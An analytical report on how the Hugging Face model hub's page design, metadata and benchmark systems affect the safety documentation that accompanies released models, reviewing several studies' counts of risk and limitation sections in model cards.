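# How Model Hosting Platforms Shape the Safety Documentation of Released Models

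## Model hubs and the documents that accompany a model

A model hub is a website where developers publish trained AI models for others to find, download or run. Most of these models are open-weight, which means people can download the parameters (the numbers that training produced) and run the model on their own machines. People choosing a model seldom have any contact with its developer, so they have to rely on its page on the hub. The developer mostly determines whether that page warns that the model is unfit for, say, medical questions, but it also depends partly on how the hub has set up the page.

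Hugging Face runs the largest model hub. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counts 3,030,698 models in its public repositories created up to 2 September 2026.

### What is on a model page

Suppose a developer takes zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model published by a team at Hugging Face, and trains it further on film reviews to classify them as favourable or hostile. Zephyr is the base model and the new one is a derived model. Derived models also include adapters (small add-on files that alter a base model's behaviour), merges of several models, and compressed copies. The developer uploads the new model to a model repository, a folder on the hub that holds one model's files, their history and its documentation.

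Among the files are the parameters, a configuration file and a text file with the name README.md. The hub displays README.md on the model's page, and this file is the model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a page of instructions for developers, a card has two parts: ordinary text, and above it a block of metadata, meaning structured fields that the hub's software can read. For the film-review model the block might look like this:

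```yaml
---
language: en
license: mit
library_name: transformers
pipeline_tag: text-classification
base_model: HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta
datasets:
- stanfordnlp/imdb
---
```

The hub uses these lines to display the licence and link to the dataset. It also links the new model to Zephyr and automatically classifies the relation as a fine-tune rather than, say, a merge. The `pipeline_tag` field names the model's task and determines which demonstration widget appears on the page. Most of the values also appear as tags under the model's name, and visitors can filter the hub's catalogue by licence, task, dataset or base model. A model with no licence in its metadata will not appear when somebody filters by licence, even if the developer has explained the terms clearly further down.

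The software makes little use of the free text further down, except to turn links to research papers into tags. Hugging Face asks developers to use this space to describe the model's intended uses and limitations, including biases and ethical considerations, and to give details of training and evaluation. None of the metadata fields in its instructions is for intended uses or known risks. The closest is an optional tag, `not-for-all-audiences`, which makes visitors click through a notice before they see the card.

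The page also has a discussion tab, where visitors can ask questions, complain, or submit a pull request, which is a proposed edit to the repository that its owner can accept or reject. An edit history lists every change to the files as a "commit" with a title and a message. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 32.4 million commits across the hub's models, or roughly eleven per model, but discussion threads on only 7.9% of models. The true figures are somewhat higher, since some repositories disappeared or became private during data collection. The great majority of models still have no public record of anyone questioning the card or proposing a change to it.

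### Who can change the page

A model's owner, whether a person or an organisation, can edit the model card without anyone else's approval, while other users can only propose changes. The owner can click "Edit model card" on the page, which opens the text and a form for the metadata, or upload a new README.md directly.

Software also changes model pages, often without the owner noticing. Many training libraries add metadata to the card at upload. The hub also infers missing values. For models built with transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library, it infers the task from the configuration file, though the owner can override the result. Hugging Face used to assume that any repository with a configuration file and no other clue held a transformers model, but for repositories created after August 2024, the developer has to name the library.

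The platform's staff are the remaining group. They run the site, and they have sometimes written cards for models that other people made.

### The model card as first proposed

The model card comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), not from Hugging Face. People usually date the idea to 2019 because the paper was presented at a conference that January. The paper criticized developers for releasing models with almost no information about where those models worked badly. Researchers had found, for example, that commercial face-analysis systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, but such faults came to light only after the systems were in use and the people affected had reported them.

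The remedy was to be a record of one or two pages, with nine sections:

- Model details: who developed the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, the equipment (such as cameras) and the surroundings (such as poor light) that could change how well the model performs.
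- Metrics: which measures of performance the developers chose, and why.
- Evaluation data: what they tested the model on.
- Training data: the same for training, or at least the basic make-up of the data where the details are confidential.
- Quantitative analyses: test results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors, such as age together with gender.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and who would suffer them, steps taken to reduce them, and especially fraught uses.
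- Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user ought to know, such as groups missing from the test data.

Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope entry. The guidance on ethical considerations also includes a sensible instruction that developers who cannot determine the risks should note that they considered them and that the risks remain unknown. Readers can then tell whether a risk is unknown or was never considered.

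Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a classifier that scores how toxic an online comment is. In the first, they ruled out using the model to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the training photographs had judged only physical appearance. In tests, the model's reports of a smile were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. In the second card, they compared two versions of the classifier. The initial version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the latest performed more evenly. They concluded that developers must update a card with each release. That standard is demanding on a hub where one model can have a great many derived versions, most of them made by other people.

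Mitchell and colleagues hoped that the market would encourage developers to publish even unflattering results. Cards let users pick the model that suits them, and once cards became standard, users could compare models. Comparison requires cards that report similar things in similar ways, but Mitchell and colleagues deliberately kept the format flexible. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy therefore "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and they thought it unlikely, in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) alongside cards.

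The purpose of model cards shifted slightly when Hugging Face adopted them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to discourage people from using models where they do not work well. Hugging Face cites their paper and asks for the same kinds of content, but its instructions introduce cards as essential for "discoverability, reproducibility, and sharing". Those are good reasons to write a card, but they encourage developers to fill in the licence and the task more than to write candidly about failures.

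### Safety documentation, and where else to find it

Safety documentation is the part of a model's documentation that concerns harm. It includes statements of intended use, out-of-scope use, limitations, biases and risks, and the results of safety tests. The 2019 outline spreads this material over several sections, chiefly intended use, ethical considerations and caveats. Later guidance keeps most of it. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for judging how complete and open a model release is, lists intended uses, evaluation, risks and mitigations among the topics a model card should cover, and has a separate data card for the dataset.

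Researchers who study model cards in bulk usually report a fill rate, the share of cards in which a given section has content. This measure is convenient but crude, because it counts a section as filled even if it contains only "none known" or a paragraph the developer copied from another model's documentation.

An acceptable use policy differs from a statement of out-of-scope use. The policy lists the uses a developer prohibits or restricts. It is normally tied to the licence, and a user who ignores it breaks the terms. A statement that legal advice is out of scope is only a warning that the model may give poor legal advice.

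Large laboratories often also publish a longer document, called a system card or technical report, on their own websites. It may describe safety testing at length, and it may cover a whole product, including its filters and monitoring, whereas a hub card covers one set of downloadable files. Laboratories also write system cards for models that they never release for download. The hub does not control the form of these documents, its software does not read them, and its users cannot propose edits to them. A short hub card can therefore mean either that the developer did little safety work or that the work is described elsewhere. The 2019 outline includes an entry for a paper or other resource, but readers have to follow the link, and someone who downloads a derived model may never see the original developer's page.

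### How cards came into their owners' hands

Before Hugging Face stored model cards with the models, it kept them in a folder of the code repository for its transformers library. Anyone adding or correcting a card had to propose a change to that shared repository, and the library's maintainers had to accept it.

In December 2020 Hugging Face moved every card into the repository of the model it described. According to a notice on the company's forum, *About the Model cards category*, owners could now "just push changes". The move made it harder for everyone else to contribute, because the hub did not yet have pull requests. To suggest a card for another person's model, or a correction to one, they had to post on the forum and tag the author. They could also ask the author or the Hugging Face team to write a missing card.

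The old system probably could not have lasted, since no group of maintainers could have reviewed cards for three million models. But the move removed the only point at which someone other than the developer had to approve a card before it appeared. Hugging Face has since added pull requests, which let outsiders propose edits again, but the model's owner now decides whether to accept them.

### The sale to NVIDIA

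On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that the hub would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and continue to support open models "from every model builder". He said developers would still choose their own models, software frameworks, cloud providers and hardware, and would not need NVIDIA's chips to build on the hub or deploy models through it.

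The deal has not closed. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies were still aiming for the first half of 2027. Regulators are one source of doubt. In late October, Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* reported that the openness promise is likely to be the central issue in the antitrust reviews. Huang, who signed that promise, has left his post as chief executive. NVIDIA published its November results under an interim chief executive, Colette Kress, and has ruled out his return, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and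 rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026).

The promise settles very little about model cards. Huang wrote about hardware, clouds and access, but did not mention cards, metadata or the order in which the hub lists models. His closest remark was that NVIDIA could help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models. He also described NVIDIA as the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models there. If the sale goes through, NVIDIA will own the software that displays and sorts its own cards and those of other developers, and a promise of neutrality between chips does not cover that.

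### How a platform can affect a card

Owners write the text, or at least answer for it. The platform can still influence what ends up on the page by:

- requiring a card, or particular fields, before something will work. Hugging Face does this for Spaces, the small applications that people host on the hub, which cannot run without a configuration block in the card. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a card in 99.5% of Spaces, against 66.4% of models;
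- prompting the developer with a template, a ready-made outline with headings or default text, such as the one that accompanied Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* in 2022;
- generating some or all of the card by software;
- editing cards, through its staff or automated accounts, or giving other users the means to propose edits;
- ranking and filtering models, which rewards developers for completing whatever information the sorting depends on;
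- restricting what people may upload or download, by removing models or by offering gated access, a setting that makes users accept terms or request permission before they can download.

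## How much safety information hub model cards contain

Estimates of the share of Hugging Face model cards that contain safety information range from under 10% to about 75%. Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things: whether a model has a card, whether the card has a safety section, or whether that section contains anything specific to the model. Most models have a card, but very few have a safety section with model-specific information.

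### Whether a model has a card

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) took a snapshot of the hub on 1 October 2022, when it held 74,970 models from 20,455 accounts. They found cards for 32,111 of the models, or 42.8%, although the figure in the paper's text is 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The share of models with a card has risen since. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found cards for 60% of models in July 2024 (461,181 of 765,973), and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues give a figure of 66.4% for 2026. Among the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026, 498 had cards, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

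A third of models still have no card. If the 2022 pattern still holds, these models get few downloads, so missing cards are probably a smaller problem than empty ones.

### Whether the card has a safety section

Developers name their sections as they please, so Liang and colleagues classified sections by searching for keywords in both the headings and the text beneath them. This let them sort 89.5% of sections into categories taken from Hugging Face's card template. By this measure, 74.3% of cards had a section on training, while 17.4% had one on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact.

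Liang and colleagues found that the fill rate for limitations was also falling, by about 0.28 percentage points a week after they adjusted for model type, while the rate for training was rising. They interpreted this as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. They may be right, but an influx of cards generated by training software, which cover little besides training, could produce the same trend.

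Other counts gave similar results. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of user discussions on the hub, cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which 18% included information on bias, and another in which fewer than 10% included any ethical information.

Rao and colleagues searched every card as of July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety. They found such a section in 64,116 cards, or 14%. A second paper by the same team, *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), is mainly about a tool for drafting risk reports. It rounds the totals to 450,000 cards and 750,000 models.

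Rao and colleagues also ran their search on the October 2022 snapshot. It picked out 5,546 cards, or 17.3%, almost exactly the share that Liang and colleagues had found by a different method, so the drop to 14% is probably real. But models with safety sections rose slightly as a share of all models, with or without a card, from 7.4% to 8.4%. Cards had multiplied faster than models, and most of the additional cards had no such section.

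The next count covered far fewer cards and found much higher rates. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards on eleven topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. About 65% of the cards had something on safety evaluation, and about 60% each had something on bias and on out-of-scope use. Model architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements each appeared in more than 90%.

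Mamirov and colleagues describe their sample of 100 only as varied in model type, size and setting, without explaining how they chose it. Since a third of the hub's models have no card and most cards have no limitations section, the sample is very unlikely to be typical. More usefully, they counted 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information alone. Searching by heading will therefore miss a good deal, and searching by keyword requires choosing the keywords well.

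### The keywords behind the 75% figure

Chae and colleagues report that 75.2% of the 500 most downloaded models had "safety-specific fields". The label is misleading because they describe searching the cards for words from a list, and a card seems to have qualified if even one of those words appeared anywhere in its text.

The list follows a risk framework for generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, but many of its words are common in model cards. "Capabilit*" (the asterisk stands for any ending) is listed under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "capabilities" is also listed under information security, so a card that mentions a model's multilingual capabilities would count as covering both categories. "Environment*" matches instructions for setting up a Python environment, "sensitiv*" matches "case-sensitive", and "synthetic", which is listed under obscene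 and abusive content, matches any mention of synthetic training data. "Availability", "interact*", "exposure" and "replication" are similarly prone to false matches.

The results look much as one would expect from such a list. The most common category was information security, with 288 models, followed by weapons with 256 and harmful bias with 183. Bias is a standard subject of limitations sections, so it would be very odd if more developers wrote about weapons than about bias.

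The word list also misses some safety information. It has no entry for "risk", "limitation", "toxic" or "out-of-scope", so a plain warning that a model does badly on long documents would not count. Chae and colleagues do not describe checking the matches by hand, so the size of the error is unknown, but it seems fairly clear that 75.2% is too high as an estimate of how many cards discuss safety. The remaining models, about a quarter of the most downloaded on the hub, may be more informative. They had either no card or a card without a single word from a very permissive list.

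Chae and colleagues' count of acceptable use policies is more reliable, since it only required checking whether a card refers to one. They found a policy for 106 of the 500 models (21.2%), whereas 85.0% had an explicit licence. The figure is low partly because they left out Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. That policy is on Alibaba's website, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. If the cards had linked to it, the share of models with a policy would have been about 40%.

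### The zeros in the bill of materials count

A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a product. For an AI model, it lists items such as datasets, licence and known limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers the 97,940 models, out of 2,942,466, that had more than 100 downloads. A generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, produced the inventory for each model.

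The inventories contained a licence for 73.1% of models, dataset information for 39.4%, technical limitations for 16.7%, and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. They did not contain intended use or ethical considerations for any model.

The extraction tool probably missed information on intended use, since it found none for any of almost 98,000 fairly popular models. Hugging Face asks for this information, and Liang and colleagues found enough sections on uses in 2022 to sort them by theme. The count for information about training was also zero, though Liang and colleagues had found a training section in three-quarters of cards.

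*Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools* (Li, 2025), a blog note written partly with AI, reproduces some of the generator's settings. The generator fills the explainability entry by searching for a source field with that name or one of two close variants. Hugging Face has no metadata field for intended use, so if the generator searches for intended use in the same way, it will find nothing even when a developer has written a careful section on it. This is an inference, because the note does not include the setting for intended use, but it fits the pattern of zeros well. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may influence which fields appear, yet they still list intended use and ethical considerations among the gaps in developers' documentation.

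The same doubt applies to some of the other figures. According to Li, the tool gets its safety-risk entry by matching patterns in the card's free text, so the 9.8% depends on how good the patterns are. The finding that only 211 models (0.22%) had a meaningful description is also suspect, because the tool inserts fallback values where it finds no data, and some of the placeholder descriptions may be its own. The average completeness score of 54 out of 100 reveals little about cards, since 20 of the points are for basic fields that every inventory contained. The average on the model-card part of the score was 19.5%.

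Comparisons within the sample are safer, because the tool processed every model the same way. Where a model had both a linked paper and a named dataset, 49.0% of inventories included technical limitations, compared with 7.2% where it had neither. Developers who document one thing tend to document others. The 2,216 models with a dataset and a paper but no licence are a strange exception, as 83.6% had technical limitations but only 6.7% had a safety-risk assessment. These look more like a batch of near-identical cards than the work of unusually careful authors, but Erfan and colleagues do not investigate this.

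### Why the estimates differ

| Count | Date of data | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models | A section on limitations | 39.0% |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 cards | A section on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar | 14% |
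| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 cards, selection unexplained | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded models | Apparently any one word from a long list | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A safety-risk entry that a tool could extract | 9.8% |

Popularity explains part of the spread. Using the same method and snapshot for all three groups, Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 39.0% of the top 100 cards, 22.1% of the top 1,000 and 17.4% of all cards, so the difference is concentrated among the most popular models. Looser definitions probably account for most of the remaining gap to 75%, since a card is more likely to contain a relevant word than a whole section. Some of the gap could be real improvement since 2022, but none of these studies can isolate that for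 the most popular models.

Chae and colleagues conclude that a model's popularity does not predict how thorough its card is. They compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer did matter. Documentation for Meta and Google models contained many of the keywords, while documentation for Qwen models contained few. When they grouped the cards by similarity of wording, several developers' cards formed separate clusters.

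This seems to conflict with *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 66,909 models from a snapshot of 28 February 2026. The most popular tenth had longer cards than the least popular four-fifths, whether ranked by downloads or by likes. The paper also cites an earlier study that rated cards from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most downloaded models than among the bottom 1,000.

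The two findings are compatible. All of the models that Chae and colleagues examined are popular, so comparing the 20th most downloaded model with the 400th is a poor test of whether popular models differ from obscure ones. The keyword count is also a noisy measure of depth, which would make any real relationship look weaker. Documentation seems to differ between popular and obscure models, but among leading models it seems to depend more on the developer's habits than on popularity.

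Popular cards were longer, and code examples and links were also more common on them. None of the 31 features that Wu and colleagues measured concerns limitations, risks or misuse, so the longer cards do not necessarily contain more safety information.

Popular models are unusual. Wu and colleagues had 967,002 models left after removing recent and small ones, and requiring at least two likes cut this to 66,909. A study of popular models is therefore a reasonable guide to the documentation that comes with a typical download, but a very poor guide to how the typical model is documented.

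### Whether the text is specific to the model

Of the 64,116 cards in which Rao and colleagues found a risk-related section, 54,448 had no substantive risk information. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the default template text, which asks for details of the risks, unchanged. Most of the others only pointed to another card. That leaves 9,668 cards that describe actual risks, or 2.1% of all cards and 1.3% of all models.

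*RiskRAG* reports that 96% of the model cards with risk content copy it from a set of 2,672 cards. Some developers do copy warnings from each other, but roughly 86% of the about 61,400 duplicates are untouched templates. Copying is not always a fault. A compressed version of a model shares most of the original's weaknesses, so repeating the original's warnings is better than dropping them.

The number of distinct texts is still a useful measure of how much writing about risk the hub contains. With 750,000 models on the hub in July 2024:

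2,672 ÷ 750,000 = 0.00356, or about 0.36%

There was roughly one distinct risk text for every 280 models. The 1.3% above approximates the share of models with useful warnings better than this ratio does, because several models can properly share a text. The October 2022 snapshot had 322 distinct texts for 74,970 models, or 0.43%. Over the next 21 months, the number of distinct texts grew about eightfold and the number of models about tenfold.

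Users are better off than these percentages imply, since they mostly download popular models. The 2,672 cards averaged about 118,500 downloads each. That average is somewhat inflated because Rao and colleagues kept the most downloaded card when several shared a text, but the models with distinct risk sections clearly include many that people use.

Liang and colleagues grouped the sentences in limitations sections by theme. Problems with the training data, such as bias or narrow coverage, came up in 30.1% of the sections, and problems with the model itself in 27.2%. Another 11.6% contained disclaimers, for example that a model is not a clinical diagnostic tool. These shares add up to 69%, so at least three in ten sections had none of these themes, and more if some sections had several. A few of the sections with none may still have been good, because the clustering method leaves some sentences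 unsorted.

Cards for the top 100 models did better on the first two themes, at 51.4% and 54.0%. The largest jump was in disclaimers, which appeared in 89.2% of their limitations sections. Some of these protect the developer more than they inform the reader. One example states that third parties are responsible for reducing the risks. By contrast, users can act on another card's warning that a summarising model may ignore anything beyond the first 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

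Sections on uses were similarly biased towards the positive. Developers explained what the model was for in 58.2% of them and described improper or out-of-scope uses in 8.1%. For the top 100 models, the share describing improper or out-of-scope uses was 44.6%.

The risks that developers do document are mostly technical. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract individual risks from the 2,672 distinct sections and had 2,863 after removing duplicates. They compared these with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms that AI systems have caused. Developers concentrated on the model's limitations, safety failures and bias. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the real incidents, but developers mentioned them relatively rarely. This gap is partly understandable, because such harms depend on what other people choose to do with a model.

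More recent studies of prominent models also find general statements where details would be useful. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth. Chae and colleagues found many warnings such as "may generate harmful content" in the cards they studied, with no account of what the developer tested, how the model failed, or what kind of prompting made the failures worse. They also note that developers seldom disclose when another company's model generated the training data or rated answers during training. Users then cannot tell where a model's refusal behavior came from or what blind spots came with it.

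Even the best-known developers write little about the safeguards they build in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews ten models released in 2025 by the open developers with the most downloads. Developers reported data curation more often than any other safeguard, for six of the ten models. Qwen3 and Gemma3 had one to three sentences on it, while Granite-3.3 had dedicated sections. Developers wrote very little about tamper resistance, meaning whether a user can remove the safeguards by training the model further, which is an important omission for models that anyone can download and retrain.

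Chae and colleagues propose a separate "safety card" to deal with this. Developers would list the base model, any other model that influenced the training, and the kinds of safety training they used. They would report how the model responded to harmful requests made directly, in paraphrase, through role-play, or by escalation over several turns, along with the size of the test set and who or what judged the answers. They would also state what they did not test. The card would accompany a standard acceptable use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding.

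They consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden their writers without helping their readers, and answer that readers of model cards are technically capable. They also address the worry that developers will describe their own models too favourably, replying that outside audits can help and that selective disclosure is harder to keep up when the card, the policy and the licence all have to agree.

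Both replies depend on developers filling in the form. The proposed safety card has nine numbered sections, several of which require tests that a hobbyist cannot run. Developers have already left a request for a few sentences about risk unanswered on tens of thousands of cards, and they would probably leave a longer one unanswered too unless something else changed. Large laboratories are a more promising audience because they have the test results and their models account for many of the downloads.

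## Metadata: what the hub requires, displays and ranks

In its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, Hugging Face asks developers to provide complete metadata and a section on the model's limitations. It says that metadata is key for search and categorisation, and that a limitations section helps users make informed choices. Complete metadata therefore benefits developers by making their models easier to find, while the limitations section mostly benefits other people.

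### What the hub does with each field

Suppose the developer of the film-review classifier now releases a compressed copy of it under a licence of their own. The metadata header might look like this:

```yaml
---
language: en
license: other
license_name: film-review-licence
license_link: LICENSE
library_name: transformers
pipeline_tag: text-classification
base_model: example-user/film-review-zephyr
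base_model_relation: quantized
datasets:
- stanfordnlp/imdb
tags:
- film
---
```

Hugging Face uses the main fields as follows:

| Field | What the hub does with it | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `license` | Displays the licence and filters by it | The model drops out of searches by licence |
| `pipeline_tag` | Displays the task, filters by it, and picks the widget and programming interface | The hub infers the task for transformers models |
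| `library_name` | Shows visitors code for loading the model, and lets the developer track downloads | The hub looks for other clues |
| `base_model` | Displays the original model and lists the new one among its derivatives | The hub does not connect the two models |
| `datasets` | Links to the training data and filters by dataset | The page has no dataset links |
| `new_version` | Puts a link to the latest version on the older model's page | Visitors get no notice of a newer version |

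The last of these has some value for safety, because a developer who fixes a fault can use it to direct people away from the faulty version. The hub follows a chain of successors, so if version 4 is listed as the successor to version 3, and version 5 as the successor to version 4, the page for version 3 links to version 5.

The hub checks the form of these values much more than their accuracy. Its web editor offers a drop-down list of common licences and checks that the hub recognises the task. But if a developer names the wrong training dataset, the hub still links to it.

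The rewards don't reach everyone either. The licence is one of the fields that most helps people find a model, yet Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study by Stalnaker and colleagues in which only 37.8% of models declared one in machine-readable form. Rates were much higher in the counts of popular models described earlier. The methods differ, but the gap probably exists because developers who want users fill in the field, while many others use the hub to store experiments and don't care whether strangers can find them.

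Hugging Face can also make a field more important by removing a default. In August 2024, it stopped assuming that unlabelled models used transformers. The hub can still identify the library from a tag naming a supported library or a file ending in `.nemo`, for example. Without such evidence, a model with no `library_name` may lose its code snippet and download count.

This kind of pressure works well for a library name because a wrong one soon becomes obvious when the snippet fails to load the model. It works less well for a statement of limitations, because a careless one doesn't cause any such failure.

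### The missing field for limitations

The header has no field for intended use or limitations, and none that marks a result as a safety test. Developers have two poor workarounds. They can invent tags, such as the `finance` tag that Hugging Face gives as an example. Visitors can learn from that tag that a model focuses on finance, but not that it is unfit to decide who gets a loan. Developers can also use `model-index`, the older format for evaluation results, in which they name the dataset and metric themselves. A toxicity score would fit there, but it would look like any other evaluation result.

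The experience with carbon emissions suggests that if Hugging Face added a limitations field, few developers might fill it in. The header already has a structured entry for emissions, with room for the amount, the source of the estimate, the type of training, the location and the hardware. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) found emissions data for only 0.7% of 456,545 usable models in June 2024. It found text on risks or limitations, which has no field, for 2.2%.

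A metadata field achieves little on its own. The hub can infer a model's task from its configuration file, but someone has to measure or estimate its emissions, and Hugging Face's instructions do not tie the emissions entry to search or ranking. A field for limitations would have the same two problems.

### What a developer must supply

Hugging Face does not require a model card, and developers who write one can leave sections out, as the company explains in *Building a model card*, a chapter of its online course. If a repository has no README.md, visitors see a blank page where the card would be.

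The hub requires a card for Spaces but not for models. In data from Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, 99.5% of Spaces had a card, compared with 66.4% of models. If models had cards at the same rate as Spaces, the hub would have about a million more model cards.

This comparison is not controlled, because people usually build a Space to show it to somebody but may upload a model just to store it. But many datasets are also meant for other people to use, and 71.1% of dataset repositories had a card, close to the figure for models. The requirement is therefore probably the main reason that Spaces stand out.

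The requirement ensures only that a Space has a README.md file, since a Space runs equally well without a description under the configuration block. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues checked only that the file existed, so the 99.5% could include any number of cards with no description. Their figure for datasets has the same weakness. They cite Kapitsaki's study of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

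Developers could therefore satisfy a rule that every model must have a card by uploading an empty one. Many probably would, since many have left the template's request for risk information untouched. Hugging Face could go further and require text under a limitations heading, but its software would have to accept "none known", which is sometimes true.

### Benchmark scores on the model page

In February 2026 Hugging Face began to treat benchmark scores as structured data that outsiders can add. In its announcement, *Community Evals* (2026), the company complained that model cards, papers and evaluation platforms often give different scores for the same model. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* also notes that scores on model cards, unlike those on leaderboards, often come from the model's author.

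Under the new system, a benchmark's dataset repository can host a leaderboard, and each model's scores are in a folder named `.eval_results/` in the model's own repository. The scores are thus separate from README.md, although visitors see both on the model page. A short entry for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, could look like this:

```yaml
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: gpqa_diamond
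  value: 0.412
  notes: "no-tools"
```

According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, only the dataset, the task and the value are compulsory. The submitter may add a date, notes on the set-up, a link to a source, and a token that proves where the evaluation ran. The hub then attaches badges:

- "verified" if the token is valid, which means that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI, an open-source evaluation framework;
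- "community" if the score comes from a pull request that is still open;
- "source" if the entry links to logs or some other outside evidence;
- "leaderboard" for a link to the benchmark.

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) described submissions as transparent, versioned and reproducible. They are certainly versioned, because the hub keeps a history of changes. Reproducibility is more doubtful, because a submitter can post a score without settings or logs. Anyone can rerun a fully specified benchmark, but a failed attempt to match such a score would be hard to interpret. Verified and unverified scores also seem to share one ranking. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists "verified" as a detail of each ranked entry, not a requirement for being ranked.

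Any user can submit a community score for anyone's model by opening a pull request. The hub displays the score immediately, whereas an ordinary edit to the card appears only after the owner accepts it.

Hugging Face says a model's author can still remove a disputed score from the model's page by closing the pull request. Its instructions do not ask the author to show that the score is wrong. Visitors may find the submission in the repository's history, but few people choosing a model will look there.

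Benchmark maintainers who distrust a model's results can also hide the model from their leaderboard, which removes its results on that benchmark from public view on the model page too. Hugging Face did not mention this option in an earlier version of the same instructions, so it was probably added later.

Leaderboards also show only base models unless the maintainer changes a setting. This default keeps them readable, but developers of fine-tuned models, who may well have weakened the base model's safeguards, have less to gain from reporting a score.

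### Whether any official benchmark measures safety

A benchmark gets a leaderboard only if Hugging Face's staff put it on an allow-list. The first benchmarks on the list tested general knowledge, science and mathematics. In March 2026, the *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* from OpenEvals, Hugging Face's evaluation team, covered eleven official benchmarks under six headings: mathematics, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language. It had no heading for safety. Hugging Face may have added more benchmarks since, but the list was growing slowly. In *New Benchmark Dataset*, a Hugging Face discussion thread for requesting inclusion, a staff member accepted one knowledge benchmark and told another applicant that the team was limiting numbers for now.

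At least one applicant has proposed a benchmark closer to safety. In *Add thamilvendhan/signalbench to the Benchmark allow-list*, thamilvendhan asked Hugging Face to register a test of how AI agents respond to instructions and signals embedded in their input. One of its five parts covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Staff had not replied to the request as of August 2026.

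The software does not seem to be the obstacle. The system can already use one model to grade another's answers, as it does for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests could work the same way. Some tests do need custom code that the system could not yet run, and staff gave this as the reason for not accepting an Estonian version of one popular benchmark.

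*New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More*, an undated news article, describes four leaderboards that Hugging Face introduced with outside partners, including one for trust and safety and one for the tendency to generate falsehoods. Developers and users could submit open models for testing.

The hub's best-known ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, briefly included something similar. Its first edition, which ran from May 2023 to June 2024, averaged six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The second edition replaced all six with benchmarks that, according to *OpenEvals*, the team's Hugging Face profile page, covered instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The team has since archived the leaderboard.

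### Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards

Two related projects record more about each test than the hub does. The first is Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition, a group from several institutions, launched in the same month as Community Evals. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* shows why a score alone is not enough. Different evaluators have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the same benchmark because they ran the test differently.

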